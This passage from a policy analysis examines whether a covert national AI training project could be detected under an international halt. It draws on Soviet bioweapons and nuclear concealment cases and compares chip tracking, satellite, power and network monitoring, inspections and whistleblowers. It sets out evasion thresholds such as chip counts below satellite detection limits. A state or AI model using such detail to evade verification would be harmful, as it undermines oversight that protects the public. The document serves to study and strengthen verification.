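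Leitenberg is certain from the Politburo papers that Gorbachev knew the program was illegal, but Gorbachev may not have known how much of it was left. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, Gorbachev's closest aide told Hoffman that the military had promised to shut the program down and never did. A memo that a Politburo colleague wrote for Gorbachev the day after the protest was also misleading. A leader can thus sign an agreement in good faith while his own officials deceive him about whether the country is keeping it.

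American and British experts made their first visits in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived. The following year, Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted under American pressure that the program had existed, and in April he ordered it closed. Alibek reached the United States that autumn and gave American officials their first comprehensive account of the program. In September, Russia promised to let American and British experts into its military laboratories.

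It never did. Russian negotiators spent the next few years demanding agreement on definitions and procedures, and access to American military laboratories overseas, until the talks ended in 1996. The civilian institutes opened up and went into ordinary research, but the three main military laboratories were still closed when Zilinskas wrote in 2016. After Vladimir Putin became acting president at the end of 1999, Russia again said that the Soviet program had been purely defensive. The convention still has no inspectors, because the United States rejected a draft system of checks in 2001 after six years of negotiations.

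### Four countries that hid nuclear work

Iraq joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, partly with a method from the 1940s that exporting countries no longer watched closely. International inspectors visited Iraq regularly but missed the effort because they checked only the facilities that Iraq declared. It came to light in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with much greater powers. When these inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away, Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

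South Africa built six nuclear bombs, starting in the late 1970s. It had not signed the NPT, so it broke no treaty, but it kept the bombs secret because it risked heavier sanctions and wanted to keep its options open. If it faced a serious military threat, it planned to reveal the bombs privately to the United States to get American help. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built the bombs and had already dismantled them.

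Israel has never signed the treaty either, and it neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. American officials concluded by 1969 that it had them. *The New York Times* reported the following year that they assumed so, and an Israeli technician gave photographs to a British newspaper in 1986. The weapons have been an open secret for decades, but the policy still serves a purpose, because Israel's neighbors and allies do not have to respond to weapons it has never announced.

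North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in seven years later. Within months, the inspectors found from samples taken at its nuclear plant that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 1993 but suspended the withdrawal during talks with the United States. It left openly in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

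| Country | What it hid | How long the secret lasted | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A biological weapons program | 17 years from signing the treaty to the first major defection, 20 to the official admission | Defectors |
| Iraq | Uranium enrichment | About 10 years | Inspections after a lost war |
| South Africa | Six nuclear bombs | About 14 years from the first bomb | The president announced it |
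| Israel | Nuclear weapons | A few years as a real secret; still unconfirmed | Press reports and a technician |
| North Korea | Extra plutonium | About 3 years | Inspectors' laboratory tests |

The table probably understates how long secrets last, because it leaves out programs that nobody has discovered. It gives the date when each secret became public, but other governments often knew earlier. In 1977, for instance, the Soviet Union spotted a South African test site by satellite and warned the United States.

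Inspectors uncovered secrets fastest when they could take samples at the right site, and were useless when they saw only what the government chose to show them. The Soviet Union, which no inspector could enter, kept its secret longest of the treaty breakers.

### Why a government hides a refusal instead of declaring it

A government that openly refuses to join a ban gives its rivals a reason to leave it. The Soviet Union kept the United States out of the germ weapons race by signing the ban and then cheating. If it had refused to sign, the Americans might have restarted their own program, which had been more advanced.

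Governments have also kept refusals secret because they feared attack or punishment. Iraq had seen Israel bomb a reactor that everyone knew about. North Korea and Iraq also had to appear to comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty because its members could buy civilian nuclear equipment that other countries found hard to get.

However, a weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. In Zilinskas's account of the Soviet decision, the generals gave up deterrence in exchange for surprise. Israel gets some of both, because its enemies assume it has the bomb. North Korea dropped the pretense once inspectors had caught it and it had more to gain from being feared.

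Some secret programs also last because of the people who run them. Leitenberg doubts that the Soviet military ever worked out what it would do with its germ weapons, which could not reach most of the United States. The program provided budgets, careers and laboratories, and most of the few officials who knew enough to question it were running it.

### Why those who find out may keep quiet

A government that detects cheating may keep quiet to protect its source. If Arland knew about Corvia's weather center because one of the forty engineers had talked, any detail in an accusation would help Corvia work out which one. An intelligence service that loses its only source can no longer tell whether the project has stopped. Pasechnik was safe in Britain, but his name did not appear in the British press until The Spectator printed it in January 1993, more than three years after he defected.

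Washington and London had a different reason for keeping his story private. They told the Soviets that they would prefer to settle the matter without public discussion. In 1990 they needed Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and several arms treaties, and they feared that a scandal would weaken him against hard-liners. That was a reasonable judgment. The arms treaties went through, and private pressure led to the first visits. But the pressure did not close the program, and other members of the convention went on trusting it while Washington and London knew that the Soviets were violating it.

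In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson model a government that has discovered a violation and must decide whether to reveal it. They describe a third reason for secrecy, which is that exposing one violation may lead to more. Other countries may copy the violation because they feel threatened by it, or because they conclude that many states are cheating and face little punishment.

- If exposure would make the cheat stop, it should reveal the violation.
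- If the cheat would not stop but nobody would copy it, it should still reveal the violation.
- If the cheat would not stop and others would copy it, it should keep quiet.

They test this on 13 secret nuclear programs that the United States knew about. By their count, the United States concealed five of them, in Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. It shared what it knew about the other eight, sometimes only with selected governments. Brazil was unlikely to give in to American pressure, but its neighbors were also unlikely to build bombs in response, so the United States did not hide Brazil's program.

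Israel is the most detailed example. In September 1969, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir agreed to keep Israel's nuclear status hidden. American officials feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection and that countries as far away as India, Japan and Sweden would reconsider their own nuclear plans. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Officials hoped silence would delay further nuclear weapons programs by at least five to ten years.

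All 13 cases fit the theory, which is slightly suspicious. Carnegie and Carson had to judge for themselves how American officials rated the chances of compliance and copying, and they concede that the United States had several reasons to keep quiet about Pakistan. In the 1980s it was sending weapons through Pakistan to rebels in Afghanistan, so it would probably have protected its partner whatever Pakistan's neighbors might do. But Kissinger's memos are strong evidence that officials did fear copying in at least one important case.

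Carnegie and Carson also identify a drawback, which is that once countries know a violation may go unreported, they can no longer take silence as a sign of compliance. They suggest assigning monitoring to an international body with less freedom to choose what it reveals. In an AI halt, that would mean inspectors who report to every member automatically. If Arland alone discovered the weather center, it might secretly restart its own project instead of reporting the violation, and the other countries would go on believing that the halt was holding.

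### Stopping in secret

States have also hidden the fact that they stopped, though the secrecy did little harm in the cases of Britain and South Africa. Britain gave up its biological weapons without announcing it, probably in the late 1950s, according to CISSM's slides. South Africa ended its nuclear program around the start of 1990 but didn't say so publicly for three years, even after it joined the NPT in 1991.

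In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed most of its remaining chemical and biological weapons without inspectors present, so it could not prove later that they were gone. After American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein, he told an FBI interrogator that he had feared Iran more than the United States, and that letting inspectors back in would have shown Iran how weak Iraq was. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 to remove the weapons, but American investigators concluded the next year that Iraq no longer had them.

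A government could have similar reasons to hide a halt in AI development. It might stop because its engineers could not control their latest model. It might then let others think it was still advancing, so that rivals would hesitate to threaten it and its companies would keep their investors. The danger would be different from that of a covert project, because rivals would keep racing against a competitor that had already dropped out, and each would have a better excuse for cheating on any agreement.

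### How far the comparison with AI holds

A state would hide a covert AI project in much the same way the Soviet Union hid its weapons program. A fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, and a data center can forecast weather or train a frontier model, so both have innocent explanations that may even be partly true. The work in either kind of project can also be divided so that few people see the whole. If 30 of Vector's 4,200 staff officially knew its purpose, Corvia could probably keep most of its technicians ignorant too. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblowers and intelligence work as the ways of checking that have been tried before, but warn that whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Pasechnik and Alibek did reveal the Soviet program, but only after it had been breaking the treaty for well over a decade.

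The Soviet case also undermines the hope that a technology's danger will be enough to discourage cheating. The leak at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of Soviet citizens, and the program continued. Superintelligence might kill everyone, including the officials who approved it, and leaders who believed that would be more cautious. But the scientists and generals who wanted the Soviet program had good reasons to play down its risks, and people running a covert AI project would too.

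The prospect of inspections can change a government's behavior before any take place. In November 1986, the Politburo began to discuss destroying its germ stockpiles because a chemical weapons treaty then under negotiation would bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. It planned to get rid of the stocks and the machines for filling bombs but keep the advanced research. A government facing inspectors who count chips might likewise shut down its large training runs while its researchers continued to look for better algorithms.

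AI is a harder case in other respects. The United States could easily give up germ weapons because it had nuclear ones, but a country that gave up frontier AI would have nothing to replace it. A secret AI system would also be useful immediately, for research or for breaking into computer networks, whereas the Soviet stockpiles were useful only in a major war. A government with such a system might never need to reveal it, unlike North Korea, which revealed its bomb.

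The biggest difference is speed. Pasechnik defected 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention, and his information was still useful. Corvia's covert project could finish a large training run within months, so a defector who waited even two years might arrive too late. But Corvia would have to get its chips from one of very few manufacturers, while the Soviet Union could grow anthrax from bacteria found in soil.

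## Whether a secret AI project could be detected today

A foreign intelligence service would have a good chance of finding a secret AI project with 30,000 chips in one place, but very little chance of finding one with a few hundred unless someone revealed it. For projects in between, the odds depend on how well governments have tracked chips, how much access inspectors get and how many people know about the project.

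### What a covert project needs

Suppose Corvia wants to secretly train a model with 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as assumed earlier, 30,000 chips could do it in about 96 days. At 2025 prices the chips would cost more than $900 million. The chips and their cooling would draw about 42 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes, and nearly all of that power would leave the building as heat.

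All of this leaves traces. The seller has a record of the chips. Builders and electricians know about the hall and its connection to the grid, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment. Engineers with rare skills change jobs or stop publishing. If Corvia splits the work between several sites, the sites have to exchange large amounts of data while the model trains. A smaller project leaves fainter traces but needs more time. The three thousand chips in Corvia's weather center would take more than two and a half years to complete the same training run.

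Inspectors would have to make sure that known chips are used within the rules, that new chips go to monitored sites, and that nobody has hidden any others. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, compared eight proposals for checking AI agreements and found that most of the attention had gone to chips whose location is already known. They think governments could control known and new chips, although it would be expensive, and they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as projects get smaller.

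### Following the chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so new chips are fairly easy to track. The supply depends on TSMC, ASML and three makers of high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it until a monitored data center installed it. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is impossible today because it would have to be so large and complex. But inspectors would miss every chip made in China's own factories unless China let them in.

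*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 study for MIRI by Scher and Thiergart, recommends focusing on chips rather than searching for secret data centers. As distributed training improves, several data centers will be able to work as one, so inspectors who look only for very large buildings may miss a project spread across smaller ones.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fuller search would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips in one place could finish the example training run in three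 days.

Public records are least complete for China. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 10 to 20 percent of the computing power in the world's AI clusters, but only about 2 percent of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Intelligence agencies certainly know more, but they do not publish how much.

Smuggling makes the records even less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines a count of missing chips from indictments and press reports, which comes to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, with a separate estimate based on the number of dealers in China and how much they sold. In the largest of the reported cases,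 American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment.

For its estimate based on missing chips, Epoch AI assumed that authorities and reporters detect about a quarter of smuggling, partly because investigators catch similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It considered rates from 10 to 80 percent. The 25 percent figure is an assumption about smuggling, not a measured chance of finding a covert AI project.

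Most smuggled chips probably do ordinary commercial work and are not part of a covert project. But American sales records cannot show where they are now. If China signed a halt, the United States would depend on China to declare them.

Export controls can help governments find chips as well as restrict who gets them, because companies that apply for licenses have to tell officials about the buyers. American rules already require exporters to trace the final users of their chips. But C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reports gaps in enforcement in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) and wants stricter checks on the companies between exporters and final users.

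A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, extends American controls to rented computing power. Advanced AI chips now need a license if they are used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

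License applications should give American officials more information about who rents these chips. But the rule could also make Chinese AI development harder to track. American officials may be able to obtain customer records from an overseas data center, but they will have no license or sales record to consult if Chinese developers move their work to smuggled or Chinese-made chips in China.

### Looking for buildings, heat and electricity

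Governments can search for data centers by satellite without asking anyone's permission. The best clue is the cooling equipment. A data center with about 10,000 H100 chips draws roughly 10 megawatts and can fit in a building of 2,000 square meters, but it needs the kind of cooling towers or large water chillers that usually serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of the rest. A data center with about 1,000 H100 chips uses cooling equipment much like that of a hospital or supermarket.

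Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at around 10 megawatts, based on a test in which an automated classifier recognized every data center in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. The sample was very small, and an intelligence agency with better images and more analysts might do better. But the test did not involve governments trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if a state worked hard to conceal them, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

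Corvia's weather center, at about four megawatts, is below the limit for satellite detection. Even if satellites could detect smaller sites, they would not expose a secret AI project there, because public records already list the site as a computing center. Someone would have to find out what the computers were doing.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data center uses almost the same amount of power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A utility company can easily spot a steady load of 10 megawatts without knowing which of these is using it. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. A government running a covert project could also stop the utility from handing over its records. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but they need permission to fly over the country and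 cannot photograph the inside of a building.

Network traffic might expose a project spread across many sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that several methods together make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such a project secret. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident about intercepting communications, because a state can hide many of the signals. They do not estimate how small a project this method could find.

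### Checking the chips a country has declared

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centers immediately if governments let them in. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, they could require the operator to switch them off and then check that they stayed off. These methods are intrusive but require no new technology.

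It is much harder to make sure that a working data center trains nothing forbidden. One approach is to account for all the time its chips spend working. Suppose Arland declares 10,000 chips, which could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of that work, the remaining 5 percent is enough for a training run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. To rule out a single forbidden run, they would have to account for more than 99 percent of the work.

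Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart describe several technologies that might make such checks possible without revealing a company's secrets.

| Technology | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep protected records of what they have run | Each side has to trust the chips' manufacturer, and insecure older chips may need replacing |
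| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data moving between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power sensors and repeated work | Sensors help estimate how much work the chips did, and inspectors rerun a sample of it | Inspectors need a separate data center that both sides trust |
| Slow outside connections | Small groups of chips can answer users' questions but cannot exchange data fast enough for large training runs | Inspectors need physical access to the chips |

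Baker and colleagues count the first three of these among six layers of verification, along with whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle detect violations without the others, so a violator would have to get past all six. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their optimism does not extend to much smaller ones.

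Published estimates of how long this technology would take to develop range from one year to many. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one promising device, a secure processor that can be attached to chips already in use, in less than two years. They expected most other methods to need years of research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the monitoring technology for its proposed US–China agreement could be ready in one to two years. The blog's author helped write the plan and has recommended grants for people developing the technology.

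Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects the first verification hardware to cost less than $10 billion, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview. The hardware might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. These costs are small compared with what AI companies already spend, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

A shortage of engineers could slow the development of verification technology. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world were working on technical AI verification in August 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Most of the promising ideas had not become working prototypes. If governments start a large program, a few devices therefore seem possible within one to two years, but that timeline seems too optimistic for a complete system that both the United States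 and China would trust. Each country would also want time to try to break the other's equipment.

IFP concludes that an agreement made today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centers. Inspectors could confirm that a data center was off, but not yet that it was training only permitted models. IFP warns that without better technology, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it. This is awkward for Amodei, who opposes a pause but wants an agreement with China on how fast to proceed.

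Governments may limit only what they can check. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a website about defense policy, talks in 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests failed because of disagreements over inspections. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive checks. The article calls monitoring computing power "moderately transparent", because data centers and their power supplies are visible. An AI treaty might similarly cover large data centers but leave out small clusters and research into algorithms.

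### Asking the people who would know

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) lists 28 methods that could help governments enforce limits on research. Eight are for covert projects, twelve for organizations that have declared their work, five for declared chips, and three for preventing the spread of dangerous models and methods.

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. Governments could start using both right away. They could copy the American financial regulator's program, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Without it, an engineer in Corvia might worry about what would happen to relatives after reporting a project.

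Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows them to do with staff at chemical plants. So few people do frontier research that inspectors could keep track of many of them. But an interview is useful only if the person tells the truth or lies badly. Scientists have not shown that polygraph tests reliably detect lies, though the CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all their staff.

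International search warrants would let inspectors follow up on tips. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. A government that demanded such an inspection and found nothing would be embarrassed, so an AI treaty would probably need to make surprise visits routine.

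In declared companies, inspectors could use AI to examine research code and report only signs of a violation, which would keep most trade secrets private. Several employees from different departments could also sign regular statements that no forbidden research was going on. These would be easy to collect, but Scher thinks they would do little against a highly competent cheat. Testing new models might also help, though inspectors could test only the models they knew about. If a country's models kept getting better during a halt, somebody there would probably have broken the rules.

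Scher recommends that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar techniques, which could be a sign of research on hidden chips. Suppose Corvia's engineers discover a better training method in the weather center and want to use it on a much larger scale. The country's largest data centers are all under inspection, so the engineers would have to reveal the method to inspectors or keep working on the small cluster.

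Detection methods that rely on people will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. Corvia's forty engineers could become ten, leaving fewer people who might talk. Scher warns that once models are good enough at AI research, a covert project will need only computing power. He considers secret data centers the hardest problem because a government could use them to run such models and test the models' ideas.

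### How better algorithms make projects smaller

Better algorithms may reduce the computing power a covert project needs faster than the draft treaty assumes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, twice the factor that Scher and colleagues use. The table applies both rates to the 96-day training run.

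| Time from now | Chips needed at sixfold progress | Power | Chips needed at threefold progress | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30,000 | 42 MW | 30,000 | 42 MW |
| 1 year | 5,000 | 7 MW | 10,000 | 14 MW |
| 2 years | 830 | 1.2 MW | 3,300 | 4.7 MW |
| 3 years | 140 | 0.2 MW | 1,100 | 1.6 MW |

The project's power use would fall below the 10-megawatt satellite limit within a year at the faster rate, or during the second year at the slower rate. After two years, Corvia could train the model with either 830 chips or about as many as it already has in the weather center, depending on which rate is right.

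These figures probably make a covert project look easier than it would be. The sixfold estimate comes from a period when thousands of researchers had huge amounts of computing power and learned from one another's work. If a halt also restricted research, progress would be slower. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls this speculative.

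The table also covers only the final training run. Developers need more chips for experiments, failed attempts and producing training data, and still more to run the finished model. Some improvements work much better in large training runs than in small ones, so an average rate of progress may not apply to a project with 830 chips. Other omissions make the project look harder than it would be. Newer chips are faster than the ones in the example, and a government could run a smaller cluster for longer than 96 days.

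Kaplan's December 2026 account supports the worry about secret projects. He writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. A covert project could therefore have matched some of the best models of 2026 with fewer than 30,000 chips in 96 days, without waiting for better algorithms. A government might set its limits too high if it based them on the public estimates.

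But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so it is doubtful that a small hidden laboratory could keep improving its algorithms at the rates in the table. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that once AI systems do the research, having a tenth of the computing power would make progress about six times slower, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8 times.

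Small laboratories can still make useful discoveries. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic improvements behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had made about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But developers need many more chips to learn which ideas work in large models, so a hidden laboratory could find promising ideas but struggle to test them at that scale.

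Research restrictions like those in the draft treaty would slow the improvement of algorithms but probably not stop it. Astral Codex Ten expects that an agreement between countries that do not trust each other will become impossible once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous model.

### How likely a project is to be caught

Most AI computing power is in very large data centers that would be hard for countries to hide. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 percent is in large sites that countries could declare. According to Astral Codex Ten, his group, the AI Futures Project, thinks that under a US–China agreement the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips by also using sales records.

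The remaining 1.5 percent of 20.2 million chips would still be about 300,000 chips, ten times as many as in the 96-day example. The group estimates that if China began a year before the deal, it could secretly set aside between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a passage from the group's analysis that a reader quoted in the comments on AI Futures Project's list of further research. Even the low end would be about 20,000 of today's chips. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

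Kokotajlo argues that a covert project with so little computing power could not keep up with the legal ones, so his case for an agreement does not depend on finding every chip. His group estimates that a country using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

This argument works better for a controlled slowdown than for a complete halt. In Plan A, companies in both countries continue to develop AI in monitored data centers, so a covert project has to catch up with models that keep improving. Under a complete halt, legal models would stop improving, so Corvia would only need to surpass the last ones built. A halt is easier to verify at declared sites, but a small hidden project is more dangerous during one.

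Koopmanschap and Barten would probably agree that governments can find most chips. They are more pessimistic because they ask whether inspectors can find every facility large enough to break the rules, and inspectors cannot find all the small ones. MIRI's researchers are more hopeful about catching projects spread across several sites, but Scher, also at MIRI, is unsure how easily governments could verify limits on research. Much of the disagreement is about how much damage a government could do with a few thousand chips, and nobody has good evidence about that.

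Inspectors also have to find a project in time. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews, spies and sales records each have an independent 20 percent chance of exposing Corvia's project within a year. Together they have a 59 percent chance of exposing it within a year, but only a 21 percent chance during a 96-day training run. In the earlier example, a government would cheat if the chance of detection was below one third, so it would cheat if it expected inspectors to have only those 96 days.

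In practice, Corvia would need months to buy chips and prepare a building, which would give others more time to notice. But the four detection methods would not be independent, because a small, loyal staff would make both whistleblower programs and interviews less likely to work.

Governments can improve the odds of detecting a secret project before they agree on a halt. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to look for large concentrations of foreign computing power, much as they track nuclear material. It also wants the government and industry to build a pilot data center where outsiders can check how the chips are used.
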